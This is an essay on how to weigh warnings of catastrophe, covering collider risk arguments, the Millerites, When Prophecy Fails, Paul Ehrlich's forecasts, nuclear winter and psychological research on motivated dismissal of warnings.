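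Kent accepts as partly fair the objection that his standard ignores the benefits of physics. Jaffe and colleagues removed the remark about a comfortable margin after the criticism. In their revised paper, they don't judge how much risk is acceptable, and they rely mainly on the physical reasons for thinking that dangerous strangelets can't form.

### Errors in the argument

Those physical reasons might be wrong too. Ord and colleagues point out that when a report gives a one in a billion chance of disaster, this is the chance if the report's argument is sound. The overall chance also has to include the possibility that it isn't. If *X* is the disaster and *A* means that the argument is sound, then:

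P(*X*) = P(*X*, if *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X*, if not *A*) × P(not *A*)

In their example, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and if it is, the chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000. The second term is then one in a million, so the overall risk is about a thousand times the figure in the report, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

It is not pessimistic to assume that 1 in 1,000 scientific arguments is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get about 1–2% of drug doses wrong, even though patients' lives may depend on them. The argument of Dar and colleagues has about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3% chance that something is wrong. Jaffe and colleagues calculated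 that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) had less than a 2 in 10^36 chance of triggering vacuum decay. No reader should be that confident, because the chance of a mistake in the reasoning is far larger.

The weak point in this method is the chance of disaster if the argument fails, which Ord and colleagues admit they have almost no idea how to estimate. Here is how their example changes with different values, keeping the 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw:

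| Chance of disaster if the argument is flawed | Overall chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | about 2 in a billion |
| 1 in a billion | about 1 in a billion |

A flawed argument can have a true conclusion. If someone finds a mistake in a proof that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, dropping a pencil is still safe. When we discover a flaw, we should return to the probability we would have assigned without the argument, which for many exotic disasters would be far below 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues might answer that colliders, unlike pencils, have a proposed mechanism for disaster. That justifies more concern, but we can't determine how much more from the mechanism alone.

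Even so, the method is a useful check on extreme confidence. Anyone who puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion must be nearly certain that their reasons are sound, whether they are a physicist or someone using the dismissal rule. The same is true of a warner who is 99.99% sure of doom. The best safeguard against a flawed argument is a second one that doesn't share its assumptions. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 100 chance of failing, the chance that both fail is 1 in 10,000. The collider arguments are only partly independent, because the calculations about stars and the Moon also use theoretical physics.

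### Moonshine

On 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the time, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech in *The Times* the next day and, while crossing a street, thought of a possible way to get power from atoms.

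Rutherford had good reasons. Physicists were then splitting atoms by firing protons at them. Protons and nuclei are both positively charged and repel each other, so nearly all the protons missed, and the experiment used far more energy than it released. Szilard thought of using neutrons, which have no charge and which James Chadwick had discovered only the year before. If some element gave off two neutrons each time it absorbed one, the number could keep doubling. After 80 doublings, a single neutron would have become about 10^24, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium.

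Szilard didn't know which element would do this, and spent several years considering the wrong ones. In December 1938, chemists in Berlin found that uranium splits when it absorbs neutrons. Szilard later recalled that the physicist Enrico Fermi at first called a chain reaction in uranium a "remote possibility", and said this meant about 10%. Their colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10% is not remote if we may die of it. By the spring of 1939, experiments in Paris and New York had shown that splitting uranium releases enough neutrons to make a chain reaction conceivable.

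Here is how the checks would have turned out in each case.

| | Mechanism specialists accept | Demonstrated reach | Measurable signs | Specialists divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burning atmosphere, 1946 | No | Bombs had destroyed two cities | None | No |
| Collider black holes, 2008 | No | None | None | Hardly |
| Atomic bomb, September 1933 | No | None | None | Few had thought about it |
| Atomic bomb, spring 1939 | Yes | None yet | Extra neutrons | Yes, about whether it would work |

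In 1933 the checks would not have picked out the atomic bomb, which would have looked much like the two false alarms. By 1939, six years before anyone dropped one, they would have. So it makes sense to repeat the checks after each relevant discovery and to treat a finding of "no accepted mechanism" as provisional.

Rutherford and Bethe both dismissed something as impossible, but on different grounds. Rutherford knew of no method that worked, which left room for a method nobody had thought of. Bethe could point to calculations showing that air loses energy faster than fusion supplies it at any temperature, which rules out many methods at once. Even so, Kent notes that the 1946 report mentions a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way. How much weight an expert's dismissal of a danger deserves depends partly on whether the expert has found a reason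 why it can't happen or just doesn't know how it could.

### The parallel with conspiracy theories

Philosophers have had much the same argument about conspiracy theories. Generalists think people may dismiss such theories as a class, or at least treat membership in the class as strong evidence against a theory. Particularists think people must judge each theory on its own evidence.

The best generalist argument rests on Neil Levy's 2007 claim that most knowledge is the joint product of many specialists who check one another's work, and that no individual can repeat all of it. Someone who rejects the specialists' account in favour of a conspiracy is therefore giving up a reliable source for a much worse one. Many supposed plots would also involve so many people that they would be unlikely to stay secret. If each of 1,000 conspirators has a 1% chance of talking in a given year, the chance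 that none of them talks that year is about 1 in 23,000. For ten conspirators it is 90%, so the argument from secrecy works only against large plots.

Charles Pigden gives the best argument on the other side, that history is full of conspiracies. Anyone who rejected every theory about a secret plot would have to deny that Nixon's staff covered up the Watergate burglary, or that al-Qaeda planned the attacks of 11 September 2001. If a generalist replies that "conspiracy theory" means only the far-fetched ones, then the class has a bad record because of how the generalist has defined it, as with "moral panics". Pigden also worries that a habit of dismissing such theories helps officials who really are plotting.

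Levy's argument supports only part of the dismissal rule. It counts against claims that conflict with what the relevant specialists believe, such as most predictions of disaster from colliders. It gives no reason to dismiss a warning that comes from the specialists, such as the one about CFCs, and little guidance when specialists disagree.

Pigden's argument also loses some of its force when applied to doomsday claims. Particularists about conspiracies can list many theories that proved true. Nobody can name a prediction of human extinction that came true. Nobody would have survived to name one, but that doesn't supply the missing examples. Someone who has heard only "this will kill everyone" can therefore be more of a generalist about doomsday than about conspiracies, and start from a lower probability. Once there is a mechanism to examine, the particularists are right that the failures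 of other claims can't show whether that mechanism works.

Not everyone has to examine a warning themselves. An American who heard a rumour in 1945 that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere could reasonably have ignored it, but that was safe because Bethe and others had checked whether it could happen.

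## Weighing the record and interests of the people who warn

Few people can check a calculation about burning nitrogen or black holes, so most have to decide whom to believe. One way is to ask what the people giving the warning stand to gain. Preachers gain followers, authors sell books and campaign groups collect donations. Critics of doomsday movements often treat such gains as if they refuted the claim.

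It is sensible to ask about motives. In 2010 the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber and colleagues introduced the term "epistemic vigilance" for the ways people protect themselves against misinformation from others. People consider whether the speaker is competent and honest, and whether the claim fits what they already know. Someone buying a used car judges both speaker and claim, listening to the dealer with some suspicion and then inspecting the engine. Someone who rejects a doomsday claim only because its author profits from it has judged the speaker without examining the claim.

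### What an interest proves

A warning is evidence of danger if the person would be more likely to give it when the danger is real than when it isn't. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a town's bridge is about to collapse, and someone warns that it will. The table uses made-up numbers to show how much the warning should change that figure, depending on which of three people gives it.

| Who warns | Chance of warning if the bridge is unsafe | Chance of warning if it is safe | Chance that it is unsafe, after the warning |
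|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer with nothing to gain | 50% | 1% | 34% |
| A resident who dislikes the traffic | 60% | 20% | 3% |
| The owner of a rival ferry | 95% | 95% | 1% |

The ferry owner would give the same warning whether or not the bridge was safe, so the warning is worthless as evidence and the chance of a collapse stays at 1%. People who expose a motive often conclude that the danger isn't real, but that doesn't follow, because the ferry owner's greed doesn't make the bridge any safer.

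The ferry owner's argument is a different matter. If the owner says there is a crack in the third pier, anyone with a boat can go and look, and the crack is just as dangerous whoever points it out. But the owner chooses which facts to mention, and may leave out that the bridge passed an inspection in March. So checking the facts in an interested person's argument isn't enough, and it helps to ask someone who disagrees what is missing from it.

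An interest can also make a warning more believable. If the company that collects a bridge's tolls says the bridge is unsafe, drivers should take the warning very seriously, because the company loses money by giving it.

### The Millerites

William Miller, a farmer from New York State, predicted that Christ would return and the present world would end in about 1843. Ryrie (2017), in *America's Advents*, explains the main calculation. A verse in the Book of Daniel says that the sanctuary will be cleansed after 2,300 days. Miller took each day to mean a year and the cleansing to mean Christ's return, and counted from an order to rebuild Jerusalem in 457 BC. Two other biblical periods gave the same year:

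- 2,300 years from 457 BC: 2,300 − 457 = 1843
- 2,520 years from 677 BC: 2,520 − 677 = 1843
- 1,335 years from AD 508: 508 + 1,335 = 1843

All three calculations turn days into years by the same rule, so they are not fully independent, and Miller had some freedom to choose where to start. He wrote in *William Miller's Apology and Defence* (1845) that scholars disagreed by a few years about the dates of the starting events, and that he had picked the earliest dates partly because he wanted to watch for Christ's earliest possible return. The first two calculations also wrongly include a year 0, and correcting this moves their result to 1844.

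Miller reached his conclusion in 1818 but didn't begin preaching it until the early 1830s. In 1839 he converted Joshua Himes, a preacher with a talent for publicity, whose newspapers and other publications totaled about four million copies in four years. Under pressure to be more exact, Miller said that Christ would come between 21 March 1843 and 21 March 1844. After that period ended, another preacher, Samuel Snow, proposed 22 October 1844, and Miller and Himes eventually accepted this date.

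After October, critics accused Himes of everything from property speculation to robbery. By Ryrie's account, Himes successfully defended the movement's honesty and organised relief for believers who had given up jobs or homes or left their crops in the fields. In the week before the expected end, Himes's newspaper announced that it had made no provision for another issue, which would be odd for a swindler. Miller wrote that he first received outside help with expenses in 1835, when he was given two half-dollars, and that he never received enough to cover his travel. His own account of his finances is weak evidence, but he also waited more than ten years before seeking followers, which would be strange if he were a fraud. Miller may have enjoyed the attention, since by his own count he gave about 4,000 lectures and the movement had some 50,000 believers.

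Some stories told against the Millerites were false. Ryrie thinks the tales of believers waiting on hilltops in white robes were mostly malicious inventions. One man wrote to his local newspaper to deny that he had died jumping from a treetop into God's arms.

The leading Millerites therefore seem to have been sincere, but they were wrong. A critic who ignored the prophecy because he thought they were frauds would have been right to ignore it, but for a bad reason. He would have done better to question the starting dates and the rule that each prophetic day counts as a year, which anyone could do without knowing about Himes's finances.

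Miller's response to the failure was partly admirable. He admitted the mistake and said it was dishonest for other believers to claim that the prophecy had come true in some hidden way. But he also argued that the chronology might be off by a few years and said he would go on expecting Christ at any time, which was a new and vaguer prediction. He added that each point in his argument had been conceded by at least one of his published critics. This doesn't help him much, because five critics could each reject a different step of a five-step argument, accept the other four, and all be right to reject the conclusion.

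### When Prophecy Fails

Many people believe that a failed prophecy makes believers more fervent, which would mean that we can't judge a doomsday movement's evidence by its confidence. The idea comes largely from *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They and several paid observers posed as believers to join a small group led by Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago. Martin said that aliens had warned her of a great flood on 21 December 1954 and would rescue her followers in flying saucers. When no saucers came, she announced that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. According to the book, the members, who had mostly avoided publicity, then began to seek converts. Festinger attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding a belief that conflicts with the facts. He argued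 that believers could reduce this discomfort by persuading others to share the belief.

Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, used Festinger's newly unsealed papers to argue that the book's main claims are false. The group had been recruiting for months. One follower, Charles Laughead, wrote to more than 50 editors and publishers in August, and a magazine printed that letter and another. The researchers' own notes describe members working hard to convert five visiting teenagers before the date of the flood. The book also treated similar events differently. In early December, Martin spent over an hour explaining her beliefs to a cemetery-plot salesman, which the book counted as part of the quiet period. It recorded her hour and a half with an air force sergeant on 18 December, after the saucers had failed to arrive at an earlier appointed time, as a sign of new zeal.

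The group broke up soon after the flood failed to arrive. Martin told a UFO magazine the next year that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up. Kelly found no defence of the prophecy in 24 volumes of Martin's later teachings.

The observers also affected what happened. When two of them arrived, one with an invented dream about a flood, Martin took it as independent confirmation of her message. The group revered Riecken as "Brother Henry". On the night the saucers failed to come, he went outside in doubt and came back saying his doubts were gone, and Martin then wrote the message about the reprieve.

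In *When Criticism Fails*, Baggio and Amouroux (2026) accept that the book may contain distortions and that Kelly's broader thesis may be right, but argue that the archive doesn't show deliberate deception. The notes record Riecken telling several people that he received no messages, and a sarcastic remark he made to Martin at four in the morning might have been a lapse caused by tiredness. This is a fair objection to Kelly's verdict on the researchers' motives. But Baggio and Amouroux don't discuss Kelly's report that Riecken later posed as an "earthly verifier" for the aliens in order to interview members, or challenge the evidence that the group was recruiting early.

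Kelly's evidence that the members lost their faith is less conclusive. Martin could have stopped mentioning the flood because it embarrassed her, and she went on channelling messages from aliens for the rest of her life. Still, one small group with many undercover psychologists in it is a poor basis for a general law about believers.

The wider record doesn't support such a law either. Kelly, in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (2023), argues that religious groups most often die out after a failed prophecy, and that scholars have missed this because surviving groups are easier to study. Melton had taken the opposite view in *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation* (1985), giving five examples of groups that survived. Kelly replies that two of the five fell apart at once, one lost many of its members, and nobody can verify what became of another.

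Heath (2012) describes how many Millerites drifted away after their prediction failed, while a few decided that Christ had begun a new task in heaven on 22 October. That belief became a foundation of the Seventh-day Adventist Church, which now has members all over the world. Far more people have heard of the Adventists than of the Millerites who admitted their mistake, so doomsday believers look more stubborn than they usually are.

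### Paul Ehrlich's forecasts

The biologist Paul Ehrlich had a long record of forecasts, some of them dated. In a 1967 article he wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in famines between 1970 and 1985, according to the Washington Examiner's *Paul Ehrlich 1932-2026* (2026). The Hoover Institution's *Reality and Rhetoric in Environmental Discourse*, a set of slides by a critic, quotes several later forecasts. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), Ehrlich wrote that the famines would come in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now". In 1990 he thought it safe to predict that starvation and disease would raise death rates over most of the planet. In January 2023 he predicted that the next few decades would end the kind of civilisation we are used to.

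Famines did kill several million people in the 1970s, in Bangladesh, Cambodia and elsewhere, but not hundreds of millions. The world's population has more than doubled since 1968, and a smaller share of people go hungry. AIDS did raise death rates in southern Africa after 1990, but death rates fell in most of the world. It is too early to judge the 2023 forecast.

Ehrlich ruled out the defence that new varieties of wheat and rice averted the famines he predicted, because he said that no crash programme could prevent them. Farmers in India and Pakistan were also already planting the new wheat when his book came out.

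The Washington Examiner's obituary of Paul Ehrlich says that prophecy "paid pretty well". *The Population Bomb* was a best-seller, and in the same year Ehrlich co-founded the campaign group Zero Population Growth (Nater 2026, *Population Connection's statement on Paul Ehrlich's passing*). But someone who honestly expected mass starvation would also have written a book and started a campaign, so neither is much evidence of insincerity.

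The failed forecasts are a much better reason for distrust. Ehrlich predicted disaster in 1968, 1990 and 2023, although the food supply had improved greatly in between, and he would probably have predicted it whether or not the world was in danger. Like the ferry owner's warning, the 2023 forecast should therefore change a listener's mind very little, even if money had nothing to do with it. Ehrlich's standing as a scientist doesn't alter this much. Stanford's *Biologist and environmentalist Paul Ehrlich has died* (2026) describes a prolific researcher with many prestigious awards, but someone who knows how animal populations grow may not know how farmers and traders will respond to a shortage.

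The false alarm also did harm. Dorling (2026), in *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary*, writes that Ehrlich's overemphasis on population growth influenced oppressive policies.

### The bet with Julian Simon

People who want to show that doomsayers are wrong often cite a bet that Ehrlich lost. Ehrlich expected population growth to use up resources quickly and make them much more expensive, as Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) explains. The economist Julian Simon disagreed, and in 1980 they bet on the price of $1,000 worth of copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. If it rose faster than inflation over ten years, Simon would pay Ehrlich; otherwise Ehrlich would pay him. By 1990 the real price had fallen by 36%, according to Pooley and Tupy's *Luck or insight* (2020), and Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque.

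*Luck or Skill* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2009) found that Ehrlich would have won the same bet in most other decades since 1900. HumanProgress' *Luck or insight* puts the figure at 61.2% of 98 ten-year periods, so the result depended heavily on when the bet began.

But those 98 periods overlap. The decade from 1950 to 1960 and the one from 1951 to 1961 share nine years, and there are only about ten separate decades in the data. Ehrlich's score is therefore more like six wins out of ten, and a person tossing a fair coin would do at least that well 38% of the time. The figures show that Simon was lucky in the choice of decade, but they are poor evidence that metals generally get scarcer.

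Lawn (2010), in *On the Ehrlich-Simon bet*, also thinks Simon was lucky, and argues that prices measure how scarce one resource is compared with others, not how much of everything is left. Even if Ehrlich had won, expensive tungsten wouldn't have shown that civilisation was about to collapse. The famine forecast is much better evidence about Ehrlich's reliability, because it was about people dying and gave a date.

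### Twenty or thirty years

Ben Landau-Taylor, who writes about society and industry, sees a pattern in such predictions. In Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*, published in April 2026, Landau-Taylor argues that the public had no great fear of technology destroying civilisation until after the First World War. Some Victorian intellectuals worried about running out of coal, but few other people did. By 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin was warning that air power would wipe out European civilisation in the next war. Later fears included nuclear fallout, overpopulation, pollution, global warming and artificial intelligence. Landau-Taylor describes how the successful ones spread and fade:

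1. Researchers describe something that would destroy civilisation if it went far enough. Their logic is usually sound, but only other intellectuals take an interest.
2. Some of them tell a vivid story in which it happens within a decade or two. The story needs weaker assumptions, which the careful authors admit.
3. Activists, journalists and novelists repeat the story without the caveats.
4. After twenty or thirty years, most people lose interest. Usually nobody has refuted the original argument, and the public has just grown tired of waiting.

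The weak point is the second step, where "this could happen" turns into "this will happen soon". This shift is worth checking for in any doomsday claim, and it fits the climate predictions that Rode and Fischbeck collected, which put the catastrophe about 20 years away on average. But Landau-Taylor bases the figure of twenty or thirty years on a handful of cases and doesn't measure public attention in any of them.

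If people stop worrying because they are bored, that isn't evidence that the danger was imaginary. Landau-Taylor more or less accepts this, and grants that the failure of the activists' stories may have little bearing on the careful version of the argument. The essay recommends evaluating each prediction on its technical merits. It also says that technology grows more destructive over time, so we must be closer to a disaster of this kind than people were in 1918.

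The essay is less convincing about pollution, which it counts as another apocalypse that never came, because the normal operation of industry solved the problem. Yet it also says that most wealthy countries made the clean-up compulsory in the 1970s, and its list of successes includes the replacement of CFCs, which took an international treaty. Governments acted on these warnings, so at least some of the predicted disasters were averted.

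### Nuclear winter

Landau-Taylor also considers nuclear winter discredited. This theory holds that soot from burning cities would rise above the rain clouds, block sunlight for years and cause worldwide famine. According to the essay, activist scientists who openly wanted to frighten world leaders developed the models, and Ehrlich helped organise their campaign. The essay adds that real fires have since provided evidence against the models. Smoke from Kuwait's burning oil wells in 1991 didn't rise as predicted. Smoke from Canadian forest fires did reach the stratosphere in 2017, but it cleared sooner than the models implied.

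The Canadian fires are mixed evidence. Their smoke lasted about 40% less time than a standard model predicted. But sunlight heated the soot in the smoke, which made it rise from about 12 to 23 kilometres within two months, and the theory depends on this process to keep soot above the rain. Satellites could still detect the smoke after eight months.

Specialists still disagree, largely about how much soot burning cities would send up. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated a war between India and Pakistan and found that too little soot reached the stratosphere to cause a nuclear winter. In 2022 Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues estimated that famine after a larger war, between the United States and Russia, could kill more than 5 billion people. So Landau-Taylor is right that experts disagree about whether a nuclear war would end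 civilisation, but nobody has shown that it wouldn't cause a terrible famine.

Looking at motives doesn't help here. Robock has campaigned against nuclear weapons, and Los Alamos designs them. Anyone who ignored scientists with an interest in the answer would have to discard both results and would still not know how high the soot rises.

### The attraction of the end

Landau-Taylor thinks there is a huge audience for stories of doom. Levy, in *Dreaming of the End of the World*, argues that we should discount warnings to some extent for this reason. Many people enjoy predictions of disaster much as they enjoy a zombie film, and some who say they believe a prediction are really absorbed in make-believe. Levy suggests two signs of this, which are that they accept very weak evidence and that they don't act on what they say. In a 2012 poll, 8% of people around the world named that December as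 the date of the apocalypse, but few seem to have taken out large loans, even though they would never have had to repay them if the prediction were true.

Levy thinks climate scientists are different from other people who warn of doom. They check their evidence unusually carefully because well-funded critics are looking for mistakes. Some of these scientists have also decided not to have children.

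Only a person's care with evidence bears on whether their warning is true. Making sacrifices for a belief shows sincerity, but the Millerites were sincere and still wrong. Levy writes that there are only a few, largely anecdotal, reports of Millerites giving up their businesses or doing anything else they would regret. Ryrie's account of relief funds suggests that such sacrifices were more common, although neither writer gives a number.

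Levy also considers how many experts agree. Relatively few experts endorsed Ehrlich's forecasts, even though his book became famous. Similarly, most 1970s papers on future climate predicted warming, though people now remember scientists of that decade predicting an ice age.

### Resemblance to a sect

Critics sometimes dismiss a group that warns of doomsday because it looks like a sect. Like the claim that "this time is different," this resemblance is weak evidence if it is about equally common among groups that turn out to be right and groups that turn out to be wrong.

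Suppose that one in ten groups predicting some disaster is right, and that 80% of the wrong groups and 70% of the right ones are intensely devoted to the cause. Learning that a group is devoted should lower the chance that it is right from 10% to only about 9%. People who think that everyone is about to die will usually be intense about it, whether or not they have good reasons. Now suppose that 60% of the wrong groups refuse to say what would change their minds, but only 10% of the right ones do. Learning that a group refuses should lower the chance that it is right from 10% to about 2%.

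The figures are invented, but the difference is real. A group is less credible if its main evidence is a private revelation, as Martin's was, if it moves the date without admitting that the first prediction failed, or if it expels members who raise objections, because each of these makes mistakes harder to find. Emotional meetings, young members and an admired leader are much weaker evidence against a group. Chlorine would still have destroyed ozone if Rowland and Molina had held emotional meetings about it every week.

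Someone judging a warning can also count the same evidence twice. Predicting the end of the world is one way a group can resemble a sect. If they started from a low probability because such predictions have a poor record, they shouldn't lower it again for that resemblance.

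## Telling prudent filtering from motivated dismissal

Motivated dismissal means rejecting a warning because it would be unwelcome or against one's interests if true, not because of the evidence. It is hard to recognise because it can sound like good sense. Suppose a newspaper reports that research on engineered viruses could end civilisation. A nurse with one free evening says that people are always predicting the end of the world, and turns the page. The director of a laboratory that does such research says the same thing, and the remark is just as true. To tell whether either of them is being prudent, we have to look at how they treat other predictions of doom, especially when dismissing them would go against their own interests.

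### Signs of an honest filter

Someone who rejects predictions of disaster because predictions usually fail should also consider the failed predictions of progress. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha predicted that people would learn to get controlled energy from nuclear fusion within two decades, and they didn't. An investor who dismisses a warning about fusion reactors, then buys shares because a company promises fusion power in ten years, isn't going by the record of predictions.

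Assurances of safety are sometimes wrong too. In 1990, during Britain's mad cow disease epidemic, the agriculture minister John Gummer offered his young daughter a burger in front of the cameras to show that beef was safe. Six years later the government announced a probable link between the cattle disease and a fatal human one, which has since killed 178 people in Britain. The preface to the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) partly blames such misplaced certainty for the public's loss of trust in scientists. Since most food on sale is safe, a person may still trust assurances more than warnings, but they should first count the failures of both.

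Another test is whether the person would still dismiss the warning if the remedy were easy, or were something they already wanted. Bangor Daily News' *Why free marketeers don't accept climate science* (2014) compares a patient who is told the cure is long and painful, and asks the doctor, "Are you sure?", with one who is told the cure is a pill, and takes it. The first patient is right to want a second opinion, since a harsher remedy calls for stronger evidence before acting. But the harshness of the remedy doesn't change the chance that the patient is ill, so it would be a mistake to reason, "I can't face surgery, so it can't be cancer." The laboratory director could imagine that the proposed precaution was a cheap air filter instead of closure. If the danger then seems more likely, reluctance to close the laboratory has been distorting the director's estimate of the danger.

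Someone who filters honestly can also say what evidence would end the dismissal. In February 2025 astronomers put the chance that the asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032 at 3.1%, and within a week better measurements of its orbit had brought the figure close to zero. Someone who ignored the story could have said, "I'll start reading if it's still above 1% in April," which would have been a good policy for an asteroid that could at worst have destroyed a city. Someone who says "I'll believe it when it hits" has also named evidence, but it would come too late to be useful.

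Finally, it matters whether the person chose the reference class before seeing the case. Suppose a warning about a pesticide could reasonably count as a health scare, a campaign against business, a chemical poisoning or a farming dispute, and each class independently has a 50% chance of looking bad enough to justify dismissal. Someone who is free to choose afterwards then has a 94% chance of finding at least one that does. It helps to ask which class they would have used if a foreign competitor had made the pesticide.

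People can fail these tests innocently. The nurse has probably never thought about what would change her mind, so she may have no answer ready. Knowingly continuing to apply the rule unevenly is stronger evidence of motivated dismissal.

### When the remedy is unwelcome

In *Solution Aversion* (2014), Campbell and Kay tested whether people doubt a problem because they dislike its usual solution. In one experiment, Republicans and Democrats read that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the 21st century, together with a proposed remedy. According to Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014), 22% of Republicans believed temperatures would rise at least that much when the remedy was a carbon tax or some other regulation. When the remedy relied on the free market, such as new green technology, 55% did. The remedy made no difference to Democrats' answers.

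Liberals did something similar with crime. Those who supported gun control were more likely to play down the number of violent break-ins when the proposed solution was looser gun laws.

The experiments had between 120 and 188 participants each, so the size of the effect is uncertain. If each group included 30 Republicans, the margin of error on the 33-point gap would be about 23 points. Distrust of the source may also explain part of the gap. A reader who sees a temperature forecast next to a call for a carbon tax may conclude that a political opponent wrote both, and trust the forecast less. That conclusion may be mistaken, but it is different from refusing to believe the forecast because acting on it would be expensive.

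Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues, in *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment*, ran a much larger experiment, with about 1,500 people in the United States and 1,500 in England. Each participant first read one of three news stories. In one, scientists called for stricter limits on emissions. In another, they called for more investment in geoengineering, meaning large-scale technology to offset warming. The third was about traffic lights. Everyone then read the same article, which reported that carbon dioxide would stay in the air longer than scientists had thought and that the planned limits on emissions would not prevent catastrophe, and rated how sound its science was.

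People who value free enterprise and established authority tend to doubt such science, while people who value equality and community tend to accept it. The Cultural Cognition Project, Kahan's research group, reports that the two camps were further apart after the story about stricter limits and closer together after the one about geoengineering. People who read the geoengineering story were also slightly more worried about climate change than those who read about traffic lights. This fits solution aversion, though Skuce (2015), in *Does providing information on geoengineering reduce climate polarization?*, disputes that the experiment reduced polarisation. A gap can also narrow because believers become less convinced, which would not make the doubters' dismissal more honest.

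Kahan and colleagues suggest a social motive. One citizen's opinion about the climate has almost no effect on the climate, but it can lose them friends, so it may suit each person to believe what their friends believe. The laboratory director's junior staff might dismiss a warning for this reason even if they could easily find other jobs.

### Frightening messages and a just world

A warning can be unwelcome even without a remedy, because it is frightening or seems unfair. In *Apocalypse Soon?*, Feinberg and Willer (2011) proposed that terrible forecasts threaten people's belief that the world is just and orderly, and that people protect this belief by doubting the forecast.

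The Association for Psychological Science's *Dire Messages About Global Warming Can Backfire, Study Shows* describes the first experiment, in which 97 Berkeley undergraduates answered questions about how fair they thought the world was. They then read an article on global warming that ended with either apocalyptic consequences or possible solutions. Among those who believed strongly in a just world, the apocalyptic ending increased scepticism about global warming and the hopeful one reduced it.

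The second experiment tried to change the belief itself. Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism* reports that 45 people in 15 American cities unscrambled sentences. Half got sentences such as "Somehow justice will always prevail", and the others got sentences that denied this. They all watched a video of innocent children in danger, to illustrate the threat to future generations. Those who had unscrambled the sentences saying that justice prevails became more sceptical and less willing to reduce their own emissions.

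These samples are very small for a claim about how people in general respond to warnings. An experiment with 45 people in two groups has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.85 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. Climate messages typically shift American attitudes by about a tenth of that. A study this small can easily miss a real effect, and it is likely to overestimate any effect it does find.

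Feinberg and Willer have since acknowledged that their original studies were underpowered. In *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change* (Willer, Abeles and colleagues, 2021), they and their co-authors proposed to repeat the studies with 6,860 people. Until a test on that scale supports the finding, it is an interesting conjecture and a poor basis for telling somebody that they reject a warning because they can't bear an unjust world.

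Two related findings failed to replicate when other researchers tested them again. Earlier work had suggested that conservatives would respond better to environmental messages that appealed to patriotism and other conservative values. FORRT's *Red, white, and blue enough to be green*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one failed attempt to repeat this, from 2026. Another entry, FORRT's *Past-focused environmental comparisons promote proenvironmental outcomes for conservatives*, lists a failed 2024 attempt to repeat a finding that conservatives respond better to comparisons with the past. Neither attempt tested solution aversion or belief in a just world, but both are reasons to be careful with small, appealing results about why conservatives doubt environmental warnings.

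### Choosing not to know

Someone who doesn't want to believe a warning can also avoid finding out whether it is true. In 2007 Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang published an experiment in which players divided money with a stranger. In one version, players could take $6 and leave the stranger $1, or they could each get $5, and 74% chose the equal split. In another version, players knew their own payments but not whether the $6 option was good or bad for the stranger. They could click a button to find out for free, but 44% didn't. In the games where the $6 option was bad for the stranger, only 38% of players chose the $5 option.

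That experiment had only about 50 people making these choices, but the result has held up well. In 2023 Linh Vu and colleagues combined similar experiments, with 6,531 participants in total. About 40% avoided free information about how their choice would affect somebody else, and people were about 16 percentage points less generous when they could avoid it than when they were told.

Some people will even pay not to know. Ananda Ganguly and Joshua Tasoff gave students the chance to pay to avoid a herpes test, and three times as many avoided the test for the more feared type of the virus as for the less feared type.

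Avoiding information is sometimes sensible, as it is for the reader with 20 alarming books and one free evening. But that defence depends on how long it takes to look. If a trusted friend who had read all 20 offered to say in one sentence whether any was worth reading, a reader who was only short of time would want to hear the answer. The laboratory director might prefer that nobody asked, because an answer could create a duty to act. A company that declines to commission a safety study costing little compared with its product's sales behaves more like Dana's players than like the busy reader.

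### Ordinary updating from different starting points

Psychologists often infer motivated reasoning from how people judge evidence. In a 1979 experiment, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave 48 students two studies of the death penalty that reached opposite conclusions. Supporters of the death penalty thought the study that favoured it was better, and opponents thought the other one was. Both sides seemed to be protecting what they wanted to believe.

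Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, argue that the usual experiments often can't show that political motives cause people to reject evidence. People on opposite political sides want different conclusions, but they also start with different beliefs about the facts, partly because they have read different newspapers and talked to different people. People can reasonably be more suspicious of a study with a surprising result, just as most would check a thermometer that showed a healthy child had a temperature of 45°C.

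Suppose a study reports that a chemical is dangerous. The study is either sound, in which case its conclusion is certainly correct, or worthless, in which case its conclusion is no better than a coin toss. Before seeing its conclusion, two readers both think the study is equally likely to be sound or worthless, but one is already 90% sure the chemical is dangerous and the other only 10% sure. Neither cares what the answer is.

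| After reading the study | Reader who began at 90% | Reader who began at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the study is sound | 64% | 17% |
| Probability that the chemical is dangerous | 96% | 25% |

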